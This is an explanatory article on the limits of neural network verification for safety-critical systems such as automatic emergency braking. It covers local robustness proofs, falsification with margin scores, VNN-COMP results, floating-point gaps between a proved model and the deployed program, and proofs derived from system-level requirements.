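# Does verifying a neural network on its own make the system around it safer?

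## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves. A neural network is a function, often a very large one, whose numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers can test a network by trying some inputs and looking at the outputs. Verification instead uses a program called a verifier, which attempts to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, including those never tested. Verifiers have competed in VNN-COMP since 2020. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on network verification, notes that the methods in the competition treat networks in isolation, while a separate line of research studies the safety of the whole machines that contain them.

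That separation matters for the cars, aircraft and robots that now carry neural networks. Suppose a car maker has trained a network to recognise vehicles in camera images and obtained a proof that the network has some property. It gives the proof to an *assessor*, the person or body that must judge whether the car is acceptably safe. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but the assessor still has to decide what the proof adds to the safety of the car, and researchers give quite different answers.

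### An emergency brake and its parts

An automatic emergency braking system detects obstacles ahead of a car and applies the brakes when a collision is close. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) models one in simulation. A neural network classifies each camera image as containing a vehicle or not. The braking controller, which is conventional software, uses this classification, the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to switch between four modes: safe, warning, braking, and collision mitigation (full braking when a crash is already unavoidable). How the car slows depends on its brakes, transmission and weight. The system's surroundings include the road, the objects on it and the lighting. The modelled car also has a radar that measures the distance to anything within 30 metres, so the camera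 and network matter only for obstacles farther away, where a detection puts the controller into warning mode.

The *component* is the detection network alone, a function that turns a picture into an answer. For colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels, it has $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible inputs, almost none of which look like a road. The function does not include speed, distance or brakes.

The *system* is the network together with the sensors, the other software, the car and its surroundings. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) write such a system as $W(S(N))$, where $N$ is the network, $S$ is the conventional software that calls it, and $W$ is the physical world in which the software acts. A proof about the component covers only $N$, but collisions happen in $W$.

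These parts form a *closed loop*, because the network's outputs change its own later inputs. If the network detects a vehicle, the car slows, which changes the distance at which the next picture shows that vehicle. One missed detection may therefore do no harm if the next picture arrives in time and the network gets it right, but a run of small errors, each tolerable by itself, may end in a crash. Researchers call verifying the network by itself *open-loop verification*, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) contrasts this with verifying the network and the machine's motion together.

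### What a verifier takes in and what it gives back

Neural network verification is a branch of formal verification, which engineers also apply to computer chips and ordinary programs. Formal verification needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment, and a property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the traditional shorthand $M \models P$, meaning "the model $M$ satisfies the property $P$". For a control system, the paper adds an explicit model of the environment to make the assumptions about the surroundings clear. The property has to be a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what must or must not happen.

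The same three inputs look very different depending on what the developer sets out to prove about the emergency brake:

| Input | Component proof | System proof |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the system | The detection network | The network, the controller and the vehicle |
| Model of the environment | A set of pictures | Obstacles, light, starting speeds and distances |
| Property | The answer is "vehicle" for every picture in the set | The distance to the obstacle always stays above 5 metres |

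Most of the trouble comes from the bottom row. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) explains that researchers usually specify a network in terms of its outputs, and a network-controlled machine in terms of the machine's physical states. An assessor who wants to know about a physical distance will therefore often receive a proof about the network's output labels.

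Component proofs often establish *local robustness*. The developer takes one photograph that the network labels "vehicle", allows every pixel to change by up to some small amount, and proves that the label stays the same for every resulting picture. A proof that the network answers "vehicle" whenever there is a vehicle in the picture would be far more useful, but nobody has a good way to specify that property. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses almost exactly this example, a car in an image, to show how hard it is to specify what a vision network should do.

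Given its three inputs, a verifier can end in one of three ways. It may produce a proof, which covers every case the models allow, however unlikely. It may produce a *counterexample*, which for the component is a specific picture that gets the wrong answer, and for the system is a specific run in which the car comes too close. Or it may stop without an answer. Tran and Xiang note that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so in practice the work can grow very quickly with the size of the network, and the verifier may run out of time.

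A verifier may also end without an answer because it uses approximation. To save work, many verifiers calculate a set that contains all the network's real outputs plus some it cannot produce. If everything in this larger set is acceptable, the property holds. If something in it is unacceptable, the verifier cannot determine whether the network could really produce that output. Daggitt and colleagues describe this as trading completeness for the ability to handle larger networks. An assessor should not treat the lack of an answer as a sign of either danger or safety.

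A proof holds only for the models it assumes. If the environment model includes only dry roads, the proof does not apply when the real road is wet.

### Searching for failures

*Falsification* is a direct search for a counterexample. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding a disturbance in the environment that makes the system violate its specification. The search usually takes place in simulation, and the searcher must be able to run the system but doesn't need to know how it works inside. This is a large practical advantage because a car with a vision network in it is usually too complicated for anyone to prove much about as a whole.

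The method works because a safety requirement forbids a bad event, so one run containing that event is enough to show that the system violates the requirement. Even after ten thousand simulated runs without a collision, the next run could still contain one. Corso and colleagues grant that confidence should rise as the runs accumulate, but showing that no failure exists could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of them. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also warns that methods that rely on sampling may miss rare events, which are the events an emergency brake is meant to handle.

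### The margin score

Trying runs at random wastes most of them, so researchers give each run a *margin score* that measures how close it came to failure. The score is positive if the run satisfied the specification and negative if the run violated it.

For example, the requirement might be that a car always stays more than 5 metres from an obstacle. The car is travelling at 18 metres per second (about 65 kilometres per hour) towards a parked van, and it stops three seconds after the brakes come on. In one run, the brakes come on 34 metres from the van. The distances at the start of braking and after one, two and three seconds are 34, 19, 10 and 7 metres. Subtracting the required 5 metres leaves margins of 29, 14, 5 and 2 metres. The score is the smallest margin, +2.

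Now let the detection come about a fifth of a second later, so that only 30 metres remain when the same braking begins. The distances are 30, 15, 6 and 3 metres, the margins are 25, 10, 1 and −2, and the score is −2. In symbols, with $d(t)$ for the distance at time $t$,

$$\text{score} = \min_t \,\bigl(d(t) - 5\bigr).$$

The minimum is the right choice because the requirement contains the word "always", so it must hold even at the worst moment. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the rules for other words in signal temporal logic, a standard language for requirements on quantities that change over time. "At some time" takes the largest value instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. The result is called the *robustness value* of the formula. It is unrelated to local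 robustness, but the shared word causes a lot of confusion.

In the second run above, the car broke the requirement by stopping 3 metres from the van, although it did not hit it. A margin score measures distance from violating a particular specification, and it is only as sensible as that specification. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. They compare two runs that would feel much the same to a passenger. One peaks at 119.6 within those 20 seconds and scores about +0.4, although the car goes past 120 shortly afterwards. The other reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark and scores about −0.2.

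Given a score, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. The search program proposes a run, the simulator carries it out, and the program uses the resulting score to choose the next run. This repeats until a score falls below zero or the budget runs out. In the speed example, a run is defined by ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, and the program searches for values that bring the score below zero.

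Dreossi and colleagues did this for their emergency brake, with the milder requirement that the distance stay above zero. They started the car at 25 miles per hour, 40 metres behind a stationary vehicle, and gave the network (AlexNet, an image classifier) a picture in which it failed to recognise that vehicle. The score was −24.60, which means the car crashed. If the score is in metres, the car went far past the obstacle, so the simulation evidently continues after contact. When the car started at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres away, the network again failed to recognise the vehicle, but the score was +9.93 and the car did not hit it.

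### Safety cases

Proofs and searches both become evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires both evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. For the emergency brake, the top claim might be that the car will not run into stationary vehicles on a dry motorway in daylight. That claim would rest on smaller claims that the network detects a vehicle early enough, the controller then demands enough braking, and the brakes deliver it. A proof of local robustness would presumably be offered as evidence for the claim about detection. The assessor has to ask whether the proof supports that claim, which concerns all the vehicles the car will meet, or only a narrower claim about small changes to particular photographs.

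Engineers also distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification describes the right system. A proof that a component meets its specification can be correct and still provide no evidence that the specification is the right one.

The assessor may be a regulator, a certification body or an independent reviewer. The National Academies recommend that, within a company, the team responsible for verification and validation be separate from the teams that wrote the requirements and built the product. Regulators have begun to ask for safety cases. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars in June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case.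 The rules do not cover an emergency brake in a car with a human driver.

### The two positions

On one view, a proof about an isolated network gives little assurance, because safety is a property of the closed loop. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) point out in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that not every input that fools a network leads to harm. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that even a formally verified property is useful in practice only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the surrounding system.

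The other view is that such proofs are useful as parts of a larger proof about the system. Daggitt and colleagues start from the safety requirement for the whole system and work out what must be true of the network for that requirement to hold. They then prove this with a network verifier and combine the result with a separate proof about the rest of the system.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Neither claims that a network proof makes a car safe by itself, and Zheng and colleagues themselves count existing network verifiers among the useful tools. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, states flatly that verifying a network in isolation cannot establish that a control loop stays safe over time, but its method pairs a property of the network with a separate proof about the system. The two sides disagree about how often anyone can connect a network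 proof to the safety of a real vehicle, and about whether the effort would do more good elsewhere.

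## Establishing exactly what a network proof shows

An assessor who wants to connect a network proof to a real vehicle first has to know what the developer proved. Nearly all such proofs share one form. Write $f$ for the component. The developer chooses a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y.$$

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes $X$ as a precondition and $Y$ as a postcondition. Both are usually simple, often just a lower and upper limit on each number.

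In a local robustness query, $X$ is a small box around one test input $x_0$:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(x_0).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change, and $\arg\max f(x)$ is the label with the highest score. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 2/255, or two steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

The other common query checks an input-output rule over a region of inputs that engineers choose for its meaning. For example, Collins Aerospace has published a network that estimates an aircraft part's remaining working life, with rules that require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall in certain ranges. The designers of an aircraft collision-avoidance system wrote similar rules for its networks, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is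 straight ahead and approaching. Unlike local robustness, these rules define what the right answer is. Engineers can write them because each input is a named physical quantity, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many networks are built from the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a network with two of them:

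$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Suppose the developer wants to prove that $f(x) \le 1.5$ for every $x$ between −1 and 2.

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 2]$, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies in $[0, 2]$. Since $x-1$ lies in $[-2, 1]$, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies in $[0, 1]$. The difference is therefore at least $0 - 1 = -1$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$. The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so the attempt fails.

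The property is true all the same. To reach 2, the first term would have to be 2, which requires $x = 2$, while the second term was 0, which requires $x \le 1$. The range method treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. The verifier does better if it splits the inputs at 0 and 1, where the ReLUs switch on, and keeps $x$ as a symbol:

| Inputs | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $f(x)$ |
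|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
| 1 to 2 | $x$ | $x-1$ | 1 |

The output always lies in $[0, 1]$, and the proof is done.

The split would not have been enough with plain ranges, because the last row would give $[1,2] - [0,1] = [0,2]$, which fails again. Cutting that row at 1.5 gives $[0.5, 1.5]$ on both halves, which just succeeds. So a verifier can make up for loose bounds by examining more cases, or compute tighter bounds and examine fewer.

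Practical tools combine the two in a procedure called branch and bound, which Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) describe in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*. The tool computes bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it splits either the input region or an undecided ReLU (one that could be on or off) and tries again on each piece. Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, so $n$ of them allow up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ when $n$ is 300. Good bounds rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

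### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition VNN-COMP best shows what these tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors, won both competitions.

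In the main track in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The total includes 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers set by training), and it solved every one of those. Without them the share is 91%. Its results on five of the benchmarks vary a great deal:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
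|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

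The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier answered every query about the largest network, but some of those queries let only a single pixel change. It left more than a third of the queries unanswered on the vision transformers, which are much smaller but use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. In the traffic-sign result, which matters most for a car, "solved" means that the verifier found an altered picture that changed the network's answer. It did so for 36 of 45 queries and did not prove the network robust for any of them.

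These percentages compare verifiers. They don't estimate how many of a car maker's queries a verifier could answer, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its queries. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed images for which the property was easy to prove or an attack easily found a counterexample.

An assessor should also ask which verifier produced the proof. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong result for α,β-CROWN in the main track, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which had come second the year before. These totals don't distinguish false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second and solved 3,108 queries with no wrong results.

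False proofs can also go unnoticed. The organisers usually don't know the true answer to a query, so they accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool refuted any of the extra proofs, so ACT got full marks. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that others can check. Without such proofs, an assessor mostly has to trust the verifier's result.

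### What lies outside the proof

A proof covers only the inputs in $X$, and for camera images $X$ is usually very small. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns robots that recognise objects indoors. Each query requires a proof that the label stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. The best verifiers proved 93 of the 100 queries, but a robot that rolls forward one centimetre leaves the region the proofs cover.

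Ideally, $X$ would contain every picture the camera could take in service. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so developers usually approximate it with small regions around the images they have. Suppose a developer proves robustness around 1,000 test photographs of vehicles. A new photograph of one of those vehicles, taken from a step to the left, will differ from every test photograph by more than two brightness steps at many pixels, so it lies outside all 1,000 boxes and the proofs do not cover it.

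The 1,000 results may still be useful as a sample. If the developer drew the photographs at random from the conditions the car will meet, and the verifier proved robustness around 900 of them, about 90% of similar photographs probably have the same property. But this is a statistical inference, so it depends on the sample being representative, and it covers rare events no better than ordinary testing does.

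A local robustness proof also doesn't show that the network's original answer was correct. If the network labels a photograph of a van "clear road", proving it robust around that photograph shows that it misses the van in every nearby picture too. A network that answers "vehicle" to every image is perfectly robust, but it would make the car brake even on an empty motorway.

For this reason researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly within $\varepsilon$. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ was 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for $\varepsilon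 = 8/255$ labelled 57.2% correctly, and its certified accuracy at that $\varepsilon$ was 35.5%. An assessor who hears only that the second network is "verified at 8/255" could easily take it for the better of the two, although it mislabels more than four in ten unaltered images.

### The proved model and the deployed program

Even for inputs inside $X$, the car may not compute exactly the function that was verified. Most verifiers treat $f$ as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The car's computer uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. The same sum reordered as $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ gives 1. A network performs millions of such operations, and different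 software performs them in different orders.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding errors can invalidate a proof of robustness. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and from each dataset took 32 images for which a verifier called MIPVerify had proved robustness. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then had it find the nearby picture that came closest to changing the label. They randomly changed that picture's pixels by at most 0.0000002 at a time and ran the results through five standard implementations of the same network.

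In 82 of 320 cases, researchers found a picture inside the proved region that the running network labelled differently. A fast graphics-processor routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 failures, while a simpler routine on the same processor accounted for eight. The weights were identical, so whether the proof held depended on which routine the software called.

A quarter is not the failure rate to expect in service, since Jia and Rinard deliberately moved their images to the edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tried ordinary test images instead, with a certifier that uses a simple check. Let $m$ be the gap between the highest score and the score of a competing label, and let $L$ be an upper limit on how fast that gap can change as the picture changes. The label is safe if

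$$m > L\varepsilon$$

for every competing label. If the gap is 2, $L$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5 and the label survives. On three normally trained networks, Murray searched around every certified test image at the usual $\varepsilon$ and found no failures. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the check with room to spare.

Murray then sabotaged the networks. In the one for handwritten digits, he added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the original values lose digits when the million is added, much as the 1 disappeared in the sum above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the sabotaged CIFAR-10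 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%.

An attacker can also exploit rounding inside the verifier. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, building networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. Another attack uses a network that behaves as proved in one computing environment but changes its answers when deployed in another.

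How much an assessor should worry about rounding depends largely on who supplied the network. Murray's results suggest that for an honestly trained network running in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is a minor concern compared with how small $X$ is. Rounding becomes a serious concern if the supplier might have tampered with the weights to pass the check, and Jia and Rinard consider a verifier that decides whether to accept an untrusted network.

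The number format matters too. Developers often quantise a finished network, converting it to a coarser format so that it runs faster on a small chip. When Murray ran the same networks in 16-bit arithmetic, the smallest disturbances at which certificates failed were thousands of times larger than in 32-bit. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that developers mostly verify networks on ordinary computers and servers but deploy them on embedded hardware with different arithmetic. If the developer verified the network before converting it, the proof is about a different function from the one in the car.

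### Closing the gap

Jia and Rinard reject using a safety margin to allow for rounding error, such as proving robustness for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the error stays within such a margin, and an attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by scaling the network's scores. Exact arithmetic would remove the error, but it is slow, and both the verifier and the car would have to use it. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.

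A more practical approach is to calculate how large the rounding error can get and include it in the proof. Murray's own certifier does this by adding to the simple check an upper limit on how far the floating-point scores can stray from the exact ones anywhere in the region. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10, and took milliseconds per image. So far it handles only simple, fully connected networks. Any proof of this kind also depends on how the deployed software does its arithmetic, so Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

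Developers can also quantise first and verify the quantised network, so that the verifier and the car use the same arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that for the usual linear properties this problem is still in NP, the same broad class of difficulty as the real-number version. *Lazy Arithmetic* nonetheless calls the existing remedies, including quantised networks, far too inefficient for practical use. The two claims are compatible because a complexity class is a poor guide to running times on a particular chip. Another option is to verify the program code itself. Earlier attempts had mixed results, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) assembles 912 pieces of network code, from single functions to whole networks, to test whether general software verifiers can do this.

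The competition has this problem too. Since 2026 its organisers have checked every counterexample by running it in one fixed version of one program. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that for inputs very close to the boundary, the verdict may still depend on numerical details of how the program runs.

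None of these remedies covers the processing that happens before the network receives its input. Software in the car crops the camera image, resizes it and rescales the brightness, and a proof about $f$ applies only to the result. Suppose the training code divided each brightness value by 255 and the car's code divides by 256. The brightest pixels are then off by about 1/256, which uses up about half of an allowance of 2/255. In the competition's sentence classifiers, the preprocessing is itself a neural network, a separate language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier examines only the small classifier that takes this list as input.

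Developers can bring some of the processing around a network inside the proof by writing it as extra layers of the network. One power-grid benchmark includes the equations that check the network's output in this way, because the competition's specification language could not express them. Resizing and rescaling are simpler than those equations, so a car maker could also write them as layers, and the proof would then cover more of the steps between the camera and the network.

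## Checking whether the proved property bears on a hazard

A proof can be correct and apply to the exact program running in the car, yet have no bearing on whether the car crashes. The assessor next needs to find out what would happen on the road if the proved property failed. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) set out an agenda for AI systems that provably meet mathematical requirements, which they call verified AI. They recommend that engineers write those requirements for the whole system first. They and their collaborators favor this order because engineers can specify precisely what a car should do but not what a vision network should do, and because many of a network's errors endanger nobody.

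### Specifying the car instead of the network

"Pedestrian" is as hard to specify as "vehicle". Someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas or half hidden by a parked van. A hand-written program for the same task would need the same definition, so the difficulty comes from the task rather than from neural networks.

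"Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is much easier. In 2018 Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote it in signal temporal logic as

$$G\,\bigl[\text{moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(x_{\text{car}}, x_{\text{object}}) > \Delta\bigr],$$

where $G$ means "at all times", the two $x$ terms are positions and $\Delta$ is the minimum distance. A simulator can calculate every quantity in the formula, and none of them is a picture. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry concluded in 2017 that a formal specification of the network itself "may be unnecessary".

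Seshia and colleagues qualified this in two ways. The specified system can be just part of the car, as long as that part contains the network and someone can describe precisely what the part must do. Testing the network still requires some idea of which answers are right, but they think an approximate specification inferred from observed behaviour could be enough.

Aircraft engineers have the same problem, and it is more awkward for them because they normally certify a system by checking its parts. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) describe the usual procedure in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Engineers begin with a requirement on the whole system, such as a probability of catastrophic failure below $10^{-9}$ per hour of flight. They refine it into a complete specification for each item, including each piece of software, and then show that every item meets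 its specification. This refinement usually fails for a neural network, because the only description of what the network should do is a set of examples, which specify the right answer only at isolated points.

Clavière and colleagues add that training doesn't guarantee a correct network, so even a complete specification might be impossible to prove because the network violates it somewhere. They therefore analyse a model of the entire system, without using a separate specification for the network.

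Requirements on the whole car are not always easy to write either, which weakens the specification argument. Zheng and colleagues point out that "maintain a safe distance" becomes precise only once engineers have settled the context, the uncertainties, the operating modes and the assumptions about the surroundings. With $\Delta$ at 5 metres, a car that creeps up to 2 metres behind a queue at a red light breaks the rule. A plastic bag blowing across a motorway also counts as an object, and braking hard for it could cause a rear-end crash. If engineers require more room for pedestrians than for bags, the specification again depends on the word "pedestrian". A simulator can still check that version, because its programmers labelled every object, but nobody has labelled the objects on a real road. The argument therefore works best for requirements that treat all obstacles alike.

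### Errors that endanger nobody

The other argument is that some wrong answers matter far more than others, and it would hold even if somebody managed to define a pedestrian. Much research on networks looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network get them wrong, and counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. Dreossi and colleagues object to this in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*. They show two pictures in which the image classifier Inception-v3 failed to recognise a vehicle. In one, the vehicle is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it is slightly on the wrong side of the road and near enough that the car might come too close to it.

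The same objection applies to verifiers' results. If a detection network has a certified accuracy of 66%, the verifier failed to certify 34% of the test pictures. An assessor can't tell from the percentage alone whether those pictures show vehicles 200 metres away or 40 metres away.

Dreossi and colleagues don't want researchers to ignore arbitrary changes to pixels, which they consider worth studying when the concern is a deliberate attack. They want priority for changes that could arise naturally in use, such as a vehicle in a different position or a darker sky. The 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues turns this into a property called *semantic robustness*. Let $s$ describe a scene in ordinary terms (which vehicles are present, where they are, how bright the light is), and let $R$ be a renderer, a program that turns the description into a picture. The network $f$ is semantically robust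 if

$$s \approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s')) \quad \text{for all scenes } s, s'.$$

Similar scenes should get similar answers. This requirement fixes one defect of local robustness. Moving a van 20 centimetres to the left hardly changes the description of the scene, but it takes the picture outside the small box of images that a local robustness proof covers.

A proof of semantic robustness covers only the pictures that the renderer produces, and these may differ from what a camera records. Seshia and colleagues also leave the meaning of "similar" open because they thought much work remained on describing and rendering scenes. A network that answers "vehicle" to every picture is also semantically robust. The property uses more realistic altered pictures, but the assessor still has to consider the rest of the car to learn whether a wrong answer matters.

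### From skipping the network to analysing it second

A car with a vision network in it is too large to verify in one piece. The 2018 survey accepts that large systems need compositional reasoning, in which engineers verify the parts separately and combine the results. They therefore need a statement about each part, including the network. The 2017 agenda could be read as advice not to verify the network on its own, but following that advice would leave them without one of those statements.

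By 2022 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had revised the agenda accordingly. They still began with a precise requirement on the whole system, but they now used it to derive constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, which would serve as the network's specification within that system. They called a compositional approach essential for large systems but admitted that it was hard to carry out, because a perception component may have no complete specification. They asked for methods of combining results that don't require one.

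The revised agenda is a considerable change because it requires the network to be analysed. The remaining disagreement with people who build network verifiers is mainly about the order of work and how to choose what to prove. In the revised agenda, the property to prove comes from the system's requirement, whereas the usual robustness query is chosen to suit what the verifier can handle.

In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues restated the position for machines that contain foundation models, the very large general-purpose models that process language and images. They consider full verification of such a model a remote prospect, and don't think a safe machine should depend on it. They advise proving properties that engineers can state precisely and that have identifiable consequences for the system's safety. These two conditions turn the specification argument and the relevance argument into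 a rule for choosing what to verify, and a property of a neural network can meet both conditions.

Some of the pressure to link model proofs to system requirements comes from researchers in network verification. Zheng and colleagues ask for such a link and cite Johnson's *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* (2025). Johnson co-wrote both their paper and the 2025 report on VNN-COMP.

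Zheng and colleagues also describe a failure in the vision software that an analysis of the rest of the system cannot catch. If the vision software leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, the planning software may compute a correct route from that description and still drive the vehicle into the pedestrian. A proof about the planner would be valid but useless in that case, so somebody has to examine the vision network, and it is difficult to know where to look.

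### Finding the conditions in which the network matters

The emergency-brake study by Dreossi and colleagues offers a way to check whether a proved property bears on a hazard. The network has far too many possible inputs to search, so the method first removes the network from the simulation and works out when its answers could affect the outcome.

The first step is to simulate the car with a perfect classifier, one that always detects the stationary vehicle ahead. Without pictures to consider, a run depends on only two numbers, the starting speed (0 to 40 miles per hour) and the starting distance (0 to 60 metres). A search program called Breach tries many combinations and maps the ones in which the car avoids a collision. The researchers then repeat the exercise with a classifier that is always wrong. Comparing the two maps sorts the starting conditions into three groups:

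| Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier | What it means for the network |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | No crash | Its errors appear to be harmless |
| No crash | Crash | Its errors may cause a crash |
| Crash | Crash | Correct answers would not prevent the crash |

Dreossi and colleagues call the conditions in the middle row the *region of uncertainty*. If $U^+$ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and $U^-$ is the set that are safe with the always-wrong one, the region is everything in $U^+$ that is not in $U^-$, written $U^+ \setminus U^-$.

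The researchers then searched for pictures that the real network gets wrong. They generated pictures of a car on a desert road, rather than altering individual pixels, and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried 1,000 evenly spread combinations on two networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, and fitted a simpler function to the answers to map where each network fails. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and did better with cars in either lane, possibly because its training included too few pictures of cars in the middle.

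In the last step, the researchers put the real network back into the simulation and replay its errors. Each replay combines a starting speed, a starting distance and a picture that the network gets wrong at that distance. If the margin score is negative, the error is a counterexample for the whole system. If the car stops in time, they revise the region and continue the search.

If someone tested the network alone, with evenly spread distances, about 85% of the effort would go to pictures that could not affect the study's results. The car uses the network only for obstacles more than 30 metres away, and the study's starting distances end at 60 metres. On the study's distance scale, 0.2 stands for 40 metres, so the full scale reaches 200 metres. Only pictures between 0.15 and 0.3 on the scale, or 15% of the range, are relevant. The region of uncertainty narrows this further by ruling out some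 speeds.

### What the braking errors did

The replays gave these results for AlexNet, including the two runs that introduced the margin score earlier:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Network detects the vehicle? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | No | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 | 45 | No | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 | 56 | No | −24.38 | Crash |
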